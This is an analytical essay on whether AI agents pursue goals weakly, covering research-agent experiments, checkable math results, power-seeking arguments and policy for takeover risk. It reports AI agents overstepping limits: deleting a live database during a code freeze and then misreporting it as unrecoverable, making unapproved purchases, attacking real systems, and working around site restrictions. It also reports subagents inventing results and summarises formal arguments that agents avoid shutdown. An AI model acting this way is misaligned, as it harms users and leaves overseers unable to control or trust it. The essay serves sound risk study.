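The unspent money is the best evidence of weak goal pursuit. One agent used just over a third of its model credits and the other about 40 percent. Neither paper passed the agents' own AI review in about 15 rounds of revision. An agent determined to write an acceptable paper, and aware that it had not, should have kept working while it had money and time.

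Kirgis and colleagues offer a different explanation. Models learn from text written by people, for whom a few hours is a short time to revise a paper. An agent can reread and edit a paper hundreds of times in that period, but its behavior does not seem to reflect this. Training may also have taught the model to finish promptly, as Everitt and colleagues suspected of the models that measured too few blocks.

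A repeat of the TabPFN experiment helps separate these explanations. Kirgis and colleagues gave the same question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, its developer's scaffold. If the agent stopped with time and money left, the scaffold had another copy of the model review the paper, then restarted the agent with the review. This agent spent its entire $3,000 in just over two days. It used most of the money trying out ideas, began larger experiments only when the money was nearly gone, and had a few hundred dollars left for writing. Its experiments were again too small to support strong conclusions, and it contributed nothing new.

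The second agent had the opposite problem with its budget but produced a similar paper. Software made it persist where the first agents had not, but this did not make up for poor judgment. A single run on one question is not conclusive, but it suggests that the first agents would still have failed if they had spent their full budgets.

The agents were also surprisingly honest. Seven of 11 colleagues had predicted that the agents would select favorable results, but the agents gave up their more attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The main agent also caught all five cases in which a subagent, a helper assigned part of the work, invented or misrepresented a result. If the agents had cared only about having a paper accepted, they would have had a reason to keep the attractive claims. Their honesty therefore suggests that they were either weakly committed to acceptance or more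 strongly committed to reporting the truth.

### How much the research test can show

Two rejected papers are a small sample, and the graders were not neutral. They knew an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. One member of the core research team, Rabanser, had also co-written the original TabPFN paper. Blind review would have had other problems, because decisions at AI conferences depend partly on luck. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, it found that a second run of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. But luck is unlikely to explain scores of 1 and 2, with confidence ratings of 5 and 4 out of 5.

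Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them, including Narayanan and Kapoor, are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. This could have influenced which questions they chose and how they read the logs. To limit the effect, they included collaborators with different views and published the reviews and much of the underlying material. The collaborators still disagree about whether the agents failed because they lacked creativity or because they became locked into an early belief.

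The design also makes it hard to compare the agents with people. The original researchers spent much longer on their papers and used far more computing power, and the study did not give human researchers the same question and six days to answer it. Many competent researchers would probably fail to produce a NeurIPS paper in that time. Because the agents had to submit something, a paper reporting a negative result was perhaps their best option after a project failed. A person's failure under these conditions would not show weak agency, so the agents' low grades alone should not be taken to show it either. The agents' use of their time and money is better evidence of their agency.

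Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the test on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, so the team could not test the company's strongest model in the first round. Several generations of models have appeared since the experiments, so the results describe what agents could do in mid-2026. The newest models may do better, although they also fell short in Hong's test of real work.

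An earlier test by the same group, whose project is called CRUX, was more successful. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw built and released an iPhone app on its own. Kirgis and colleagues take this as a sign that agents struggle with open-ended research in particular rather than long projects in general. That is plausible, but the two tasks also had very different standards. Releasing a working app is much more common than writing a paper for a leading conference. A closer comparison would be building an app that users preferred to its established competitors, which would require the same kind of judgment as the research.

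### What agents achieve when success is clear

On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), so an expert supplied much of the direction, but not all of it.

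A second result seems to have involved less human guidance. Three days later, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network. The algorithm makes no random choices and is guaranteed to finish in time proportional to the size of the network. Computer scientists had been looking for such an algorithm for decades. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three researchers as writing that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (GPT-6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The researchers verified the result, simplified it and made it clearer.

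These results show that AI systems can contribute to long, non-routine work, because each required a long argument whose parts all had to fit together. The results are less useful for measuring how steadily an agent pursues a goal, because a finished proof does not show how many earlier attempts failed or who decided to try again.

When a computer can check the answer, even a very unreliable agent can succeed by trying many times. If each attempt at a problem has a 1 in 200 chance of producing a correct proof, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99 percent. The checker then picks out the correct proof. No single attempt has to last long or recover from a serious mistake. A thousand attempts at a research paper would be of little use without a dependable way to find the good one.

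Most mathematical work with AI is less wasteful than this, since an agent can keep the steps that pass and repair those that fail. But the calculation shows why success on a verifiable task may come from repeated attempts rather than a firmly held goal.

### Does automatic checking supply persistence?

A proof checker can reject faulty proofs but cannot start another attempt, so the persistence has to come from the model, the scaffold or a person. The checker reliably shows whether the work is finished and where it went wrong. This makes persistence more productive, because each new attempt can build on steps known to be correct.

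A checker also keeps the agent from quietly replacing a hard goal with an easier one. The TabPFN agent was supposed to build an alarm, and when it failed, it wrote a paper arguing that nobody could build that kind of alarm. Both research agents responded to criticism by claiming less and adding qualifications. An agent working on the Riemann hypothesis could also prove something weaker, and Lean would accept the proof, but nobody could mistake it for success because the theorem would be visibly different.

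Three of the tasks differ in more than whether somebody can score the result:

| Task | Who decides what counts as success | When the agent learns how it is doing | Whether it can start again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof in Lean | The statement of the theorem decides in advance | Whenever it runs the checker | Yes |
| Simulated shop | The instructions specify the final bank balance | Gradually, through sales and costs | No, it has only one year |
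| Research paper | The agent must judge, with advice from reviewers | After each review, if the review is right | Yes, but neither Opus agent did |

The shop has a clear score, yet the best agents earn only about a quarter of what Andon Labs thinks possible. A clear goal is evidently not enough when an agent cannot easily tell which of its decisions caused a bad month. Kirgis and colleagues report a related result from a board game, which also ends in a clear win or loss. Leading models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could write down what they had learned after each game, but they had not improved after 30 games.

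The research agents also had plenty of feedback. Their AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human graders later considered most serious, but listed them among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents also relied too much on the most lenient reviewing service, which had recommended accepting early drafts. If the agents had lacked only persistence, a clear list of serious faults should have been enough to improve the papers, but they also lacked the ability to tell which criticisms mattered.

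Training could remove this limitation. If AI reviewers can reliably distinguish good research from bad, developers can use their judgments as a reward in reinforcement learning, much as they now use automated tests for code. Kirgis and colleagues see some promise in this because the agents' own reviewer consistently rejected the agents' two papers. But both papers deserved rejection, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done the same. Someone would also have to test the reviewer on good papers. If it passed, much work that is now open-ended would become verifiable, and agents might improve at it as quickly as they have at programming.

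For now, the difference between the two kinds of task supports a narrower claim than premise 3. Agents can work toward a fixed result for a long time when they have a reliable external measure of their progress, but they do much worse when they have to judge it themselves. This is a real limit on agency, because people constantly turn vague aims such as "do good research" into specific plans and revise the plans when they fail. But an agent with this limit may still pursue a specific goal very effectively, especially when progress is easy to measure, as with making money or gaining access to a computer.

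### Whether the model or the scaffold failed

The scaffold may have caused some of the problems in the research runs. The OpenClaw bug crashed the agent's session 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the other, and each time the agent lost some of what it had accumulated. The scaffold may also have dropped the page limit when it shortened the agent's history, in which case the model could not have followed the limit, however committed it was to its instructions.

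Yet both papers failed in much the same ways, although the bug affected one agent almost three times as often. The Codex agent, whose scaffold made it reread its instructions every turn, also repeated nearly all of the failures. After some trial runs, the researchers had asked Claude Fable 5 to improve OpenClaw. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none fixed the basic problems. This suggests that the models were the main cause, but a better scaffold might still have helped. Before the experiment, 11 of 12 colleagues thought that a stronger scaffold would or might prevent a failure. Nadgir and colleagues also found that the same model can do almost twice as well in one scaffold as in another.

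For a company buying an agent, it makes little practical difference whether the model or its scaffold caused a failure. The model never serves a customer without a scaffold, and a lost order costs the same either way. Someone worried about dangerous agents should also look at the whole system, because a model that soon loses track of its goal could still do lasting harm if the surrounding software keeps supplying that goal.

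The cause matters more for predictions. A programmer can change a scaffold in an afternoon, while changing a model's habits usually takes further training. If today's agents seem weak mainly because of their scaffolds, they could become much more persistent without any new model, and evidence of weak agency would go out of date faster than the pace of model releases suggests. Scaffold changes may partly explain why Claudius improved between the two phases of Project Vend.

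If failures caused by a scaffold count against an agent, persistence supplied by the scaffold should count in its favor, though a skeptic might reply that this persistence is not the agent's own. The Codex agent returned to its task because a simple loop restarted it, and the loop was as much a part of the system as the model was. In Nagel's terms, the loop provided persistence, and the model had to provide plasticity by finding a different route to the goal. The combined system was not flexible enough to find a better experiment.

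It is reasonable to count everything that keeps running when people leave as part of the system, including the Codex loop. On PostTrainBench, a test in which agents train small language models, the organizers had to tell GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early, so that persistence came from people. Some of the direction behind the Riemann proof also came from a person, Alpöge.

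## Overreaching agents and what weak agency would mean for AI risk

On PostTrainBench, people had to tell GPT-5.5 to continue. Other agents have caused trouble by continuing when they should have stopped or asked. Customers count both as unreliability, but going too far is not clear evidence that an agent pursues its goal weakly.

### A deleted database and a dozen eggs

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without his permission. The agent deleted the app's live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives and about as many companies, then wrongly told him the data could not be recovered. Lemkin restored it. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began separating development databases from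 live ones.

Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites, overstepped in a smaller way in February 2025. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, asked it to find cheap eggs for delivery. It bought a dozen for $31.43, including fees, without asking him. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask the user to confirm any purchase before making it, and acknowledged that this safeguard had failed.

New York City's chatbot for business owners failed differently, because it only answered questions and so had no way to overstep. In March 2024, the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot had told employers they could take a share of workers' tips and told landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal in the city. Its advice was also inconsistent. We can explain why it got the law wrong without supposing that it had an aim.

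The Replit and Operator cases are harder to interpret. Both agents may have made mistakes. The Replit agent may have lost track of the freeze, or seen an empty result and concluded that the database held nothing worth keeping. Operator may have taken "find" to mean "order". Alternatively, both may have pursued the task without restraint, with the Replit agent treating the freeze as an obstacle to getting the app working and Operator treating the confirmation step as an obstacle to getting the eggs delivered.

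The Replit agent's own explanation was that it had panicked. This is poor evidence, because a language model that has to account for a mistake will tend to produce the kind of explanation a person would give, whether or not it is true. Logs and repeat runs would be more useful:

- If the agent mentioned the restriction just before breaking it, it had not forgotten.
- If the agent obeys once someone states the restriction more clearly, it was probably confused.
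- If the forbidden action no longer helps with the task, an unrestrained agent should stop taking it, while a blundering agent should take it about as often as before.
- If software blocks the action, an unrestrained agent may look for another way to get the same result. A blundering agent has no reason to.

The public accounts of the two incidents don't include tests like these. Deleting the database did nothing to finish Lemkin's app, which suggests a blunder. Unrestrained pursuit of a goal is more plausible in the egg purchase, since it completed an errand, though a misunderstanding would look the same.

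### Working around restrictions

Anthropic has tried something close to the test with clearer instructions. During cybersecurity exercises, Claude models had taken offensive actions against real systems, possibly because they believed everything was simulated. For an assessment in September 2026, Anthropic edited the record of one such run to make it clearer that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was now more likely and attacked anyway, so confusion is unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, the models did not leave the exercise they had been given, hide evidence or try to coordinate with other agents, and in some cases they tried to stop.

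Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and accessed data that the owner had restricted. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behavior much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents. It has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

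OpenAI had a related problem with GPT-6.1 Astra. It scrapped the model's October release over concerns its researchers had raised, according to a September Reuters report carried by CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without human help. But it was less consistently honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more prone to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI's head of safety systems said it wasn't reliable enough to release safely.

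### Whether overreach fits weak agency

An agent that meets a barrier and finds another way past it shows both of Nagel's signs of goal-directed behavior, persistence and plasticity. An agent with weak agency would lose its goal easily and need outside correction to keep going, whereas this one needs correction to make it stop.

The goals in these incidents were still short-lived, which fits weak agency. As far as Anthropic could tell, Claude pursued only the exercise. An agent can pursue a task relentlessly without having any goals that last beyond it.

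Premise 3 therefore explains only some of the unreliability that premise 1 describes. Weak goals could explain why a research agent stops with most of its budget unspent, but not why GPT-6.1 Astra continued without permission. A skeptic who counts both kinds of failure as unreliability cannot use the combined total as evidence of weak agency.

GPT-6.1 Astra is also a problem for premise 4. Its developer withheld it from release partly because it was too ready to keep going, so it is missing from the commercial record. If other companies make similar decisions, the agents on sale will look more restrained than the agents these companies can build.

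Overreach seems to be rare, and it does not always increase with capability. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety testing of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of its responses, which could still mean up to 100 cases per million responses. In a coding test where the model had to continue from text written by the researchers, Mythos Preview acted destructively 18 to 25 percent of the time, versus 40 to 48 percent for the older Opus 4.6.

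### How much coherence the power-seeking argument needs

The skeptics' strategic conclusion mainly concerns the argument that a very capable system with a steady goal would seek power. How steady the goal would have to be is a question that Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, examined before companies sold agents widely. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, such as human extinction.)

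Grace argues that only a utility maximizer, an agent that always does whatever it expects to score highest on one fixed measure, has reason to take control of everything useful. No physical system can fully maximize utility, because the calculations would be too large, so she calls all real goal-pursuing systems "pseudo-agents" and places them on a spectrum. A thermostat is at one end, and a thermostat that also controls the windows is further along. A system near the other end would keep a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire.

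Many useful systems could fall well short of that extreme. Grace's example is a robot that tidies a house by following an enormous number of if-then rules. It would make a tidy house much more likely, but it wouldn't search for strange new ways to get one.

Some theorists expect incoherent systems to make themselves more coherent, because inconsistent preferences put them at a disadvantage. Grace replies that their attempts may not work. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices a problem with oranges and lowers their value to that of pears, its preferences are still circular.

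Grace also doubts that customers want the most goal-directed system available. Employers often prefer people who follow rules to people who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is a good example of this pressure. But the pressure works only on side effects that someone notices, and Grace concedes that buyers may still choose more agency than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on other people.

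A dangerous goal must also extend far into the future. A chess player who cares mostly about winning her current timed game should not spend that time raising money for better training. Similarly, an agent whose goal ends when a refund goes through has little use for power next year.

Grace's broadest objection is that the same argument seems to apply to corporations. They pursue goals, can do far more than any individual, and are hard to align with everyone's interests, yet few people expect them to end humanity. Perhaps they are safe because they consist of people, or because they are not intelligent or coherent enough. If so, she says, the argument about AI has to include the relevant difference between AI and corporations. Defenders can answer that a corporation needs employees, who can refuse, quit or go to the police, while a large group of AI agents might not need any. This difference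 would matter even if the agents were no more coherent than a corporation.

The incidents of 2026 support only part of Grace's account. Claude looked for a way around a restriction, which her house-tidying robot would not have done, but Claude didn't collect resources for later use. It behaved more like another system she imagined, which makes clever plans to increase Walmart's profits but never tries to manipulate everyone's brains to do so. Grace concluded that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, though she did not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

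### Why a steady goal might not lead to a power grab

The philosopher David Thorstad raises a different objection, which would apply even to perfectly coherent agents. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

1. Power would help an agent achieve many different goals.
2. Many intelligent agents would therefore pursue power.
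3. Many would pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Only the last claim, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, leads to catastrophe, and it doesn't follow from the others. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

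Defenders usually try to close this gap by arguing that AI systems will have the wrong goals. Thorstad agrees that they may, but points out that a system that valued green tea slightly too highly would have a wrong goal but be harmless. The argument works only if a system cares far too little about human disempowerment, or values something else enough to outweigh it. Most known examples of misdirected training involve much simpler programs, such as one that learned to collect keys instead of using them to open chests. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, it refused to infect everyone with tumors for research.

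A refusal in conversation is weak evidence about behavior during a task. Claude Mythos 5 also recognized that it might do real harm, but continued anyway. Thorstad's main point still holds, because attacking a computer during a hacking exercise falls far short of the disregard for humanity that the argument requires.

Thorstad also examines an attempt to prove mathematically that AI systems will tend to seek power. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues defined the power of an agent's position *s* as

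Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

where V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect from that position onward, R(*s*) is the reward for being there now, and γ, between 0 and 1, is how much it values later rewards relative to immediate ones. E is an average over the goals the agent might have.

Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one permanent outcome, or keep running and then choose one of three others. The four outcomes have the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, assigned at random. Shutting down has a power of 2.5, the average value of its single outcome. Keeping running has a power of 3.75, the average value of the best of its three outcomes, which is worth 4 in three quarters of the arrangements and 3 in the rest. The agent does better by avoiding shutdown in three quarters of the arrangements. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this result and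 took it as a sign that most goals favor keeping one's options open.

Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity. He also questions the way the argument counts outcomes. Adding ten harmless permanent outcomes to the example, such as ten ways of counting sheep, would make one of them the best of the 14 outcomes in 71 percent of arrangements. By the same reasoning, most agents would then count sheep, so developers could make an agent safe by offering it that option. If a sensible agent would regard all ten as much the same, the number of outcomes is a poor guide to whether it would accept shutdown.

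His last objection is that training does not assign values at random. There are many ways to harm an old lady trying to cross the street and only a few ways to help her, but this doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her.

So coherence is not enough for catastrophe, since a coherent agent could have decent values. It may not be necessary either. One reply, in AI Frontiers, is that people fight wars over scarce resources even though they are not maximizers. AI systems with fairly human goals could come into conflict with humanity in the same way, and whether they did would depend partly on what each side expected the other to do.

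### Three conclusions about risk

If the skeptics are right that current agents have weak agency, a takeover seems less likely. Taking control from humanity would presumably require long, steady effort, which agents that lose their goals within hours could not sustain. But a group of agents sharing written plans might keep to a goal that no single agent could, and weak agency would not prevent people from misusing AI.

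Weak agency might instead turn the risk into one of accidents, as Hägele and colleagues expect in the Hot Mess study, where they compare future failures of advanced AI to industrial accidents. An agent can delete a database without having any lasting aim, and the damage depends mostly on what it can access. The number of accidents can also rise while agents improve. If the error rate halves and use quadruples, the number of accidents doubles. At one serious error per million tasks, the 7.2 billion tasks Salesforce reported for a single quarter would include 7,200 serious errors. Separate accidents rarely combine into a takeover, but a single one could be disastrous at a hospital or power company that gave agents too much control.

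The third conclusion is that weak agency today is poor evidence about the risk, because the argument was always about future systems. Companies have strong reasons to build agents that need less help. After shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI said it would work on the safety of future models, which it expects to be even more capable. How much this conclusion matters depends on how soon such systems arrive.

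### How soon today's evidence could be out of date

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predict that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A superhuman AI researcher is roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50 percent.

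The main reason for the change was METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before on an index of many tests, and guessed that AI was now responsible for about 80 percent of the extra speed. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, which matches the 1.7-fold acceleration that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of so large an effect by November at less than 4 percent.

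Several methods gave similar dates for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives a date by the end of 2027, while extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to scenarios that match the estimated acceleration, gives a median of February 2027, or later if the scenarios must also match the slower pace of May 2026.

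Much of this rests on one uncertain measurement. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese report on the forecast, notes that METR's figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how hard the test questions were. A figure of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. METR concluded that growth in computing power for training could not account for the change, but the published report omits the evidence. Most of the tests also have answers that can be checked, so they may not measure the judgment that open-ended research requires.

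The group's forecasts have also moved in both directions. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, the scenario that made the group well known. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this to about 75 percent. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for when coding will be automated from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026). But others share the group's alarm. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and wants a pause.

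Skeptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor answer that research has bottlenecks. They accept that AI can speed up work with checkable results, such as making existing systems more efficient. But a research program also needs computing power, data from real-world experiments, and people or machines that can judge which ideas are worth pursuing. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole program speeds up by

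1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

This is Amdahl's law, from computer engineering. If AI makes half of the work 100 times faster, the whole program goes only about twice as fast. If it makes 90 percent of the work 100 times faster, the program goes about nine times as fast.

The dispute is therefore largely about how much of the work AI can speed up. Reviewers' rejection of the two research papers suggests that agents still cannot do an important part of it, although Narayanan and Kapoor admit that AI might improve itself without doing open-ended research well. Bottlenecks are a weaker objection to the straight-line forecast, which already assumes that automation brings no further acceleration. They would delay the predicted outcome only if they slowed progress below its present rate. A better objection is that steady gains on tests with checkable answers may never produce good research judgment.

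If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, it will by definition be good at the open-ended work that today's agents do badly. The current evidence for weak agency would then be out of date within about a year.

### Which policies follow

Each conclusion about risk favors different policies, and each could prove costly if it is wrong.

| Conclusion | Policies it favors | Cost if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
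| Takeover is less likely | Spend more on misuse and present harms, and do not restrict development because of takeover | An agent with steady goals arrives when few controls exist |
| The risk is accidents | Limit agents' access, keep backups, report incidents and make companies liable for damage | Controls that catch random errors fail against an agent that works around them |
| Today's agents say little | Slow or pause development, protect models from theft and negotiate an international agreement | Useful technology comes later for the sake of a distant or unreal danger |

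Thorstad's position is closest to the first row. He thinks the unprecedented political concern about existential risk should have an equally strong argument behind it. His examples of this concern include Britain's 2023 summit and SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. He does not argue against any particular measure.

Lifland and colleagues urgently want what the third row describes. They argue that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that China could probably steal the method for training one. They would like the whole industry to pause first and governments to reach an agreement afterward. The AI Futures Project has also published tentative proposals for regulating AI development in the United States.

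People who hold any of these views could agree to limit what agents can reach, as Replit did with its databases and Anthropic did with web access. The software would have to enforce these limits. Lemkin's agent ignored a code freeze, and Claude got around some restrictions that were more than instructions. Written instructions may be enough for an agent that makes occasional mistakes, but the airline booking system, which relies on the agent to check the cancellation rules, would be a poor model for anything important.

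They could also agree on testing for overreach and deception before release, which is how OpenAI found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra. Companies could share the logs of serious incidents with outside researchers, who could run the tests that distinguish a blunder from the unrestrained pursuit of a goal. These measures would be worth taking to prevent accidents, even if nobody ever built an AI system that sought power.

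A conditional pause might be possible, and would be much easier to agree on than a pause now. Anyone reassured by weak agency has reason to change their mind if agents begin to keep goals from one task to the next, hide what they do or gather resources they don't need. Governments could decide in advance which test results would trigger stricter rules. Lifland and colleagues could reasonably object that the trigger might come too late, since the acceleration METR reported in November was very unlikely under their own model only three months earlier.
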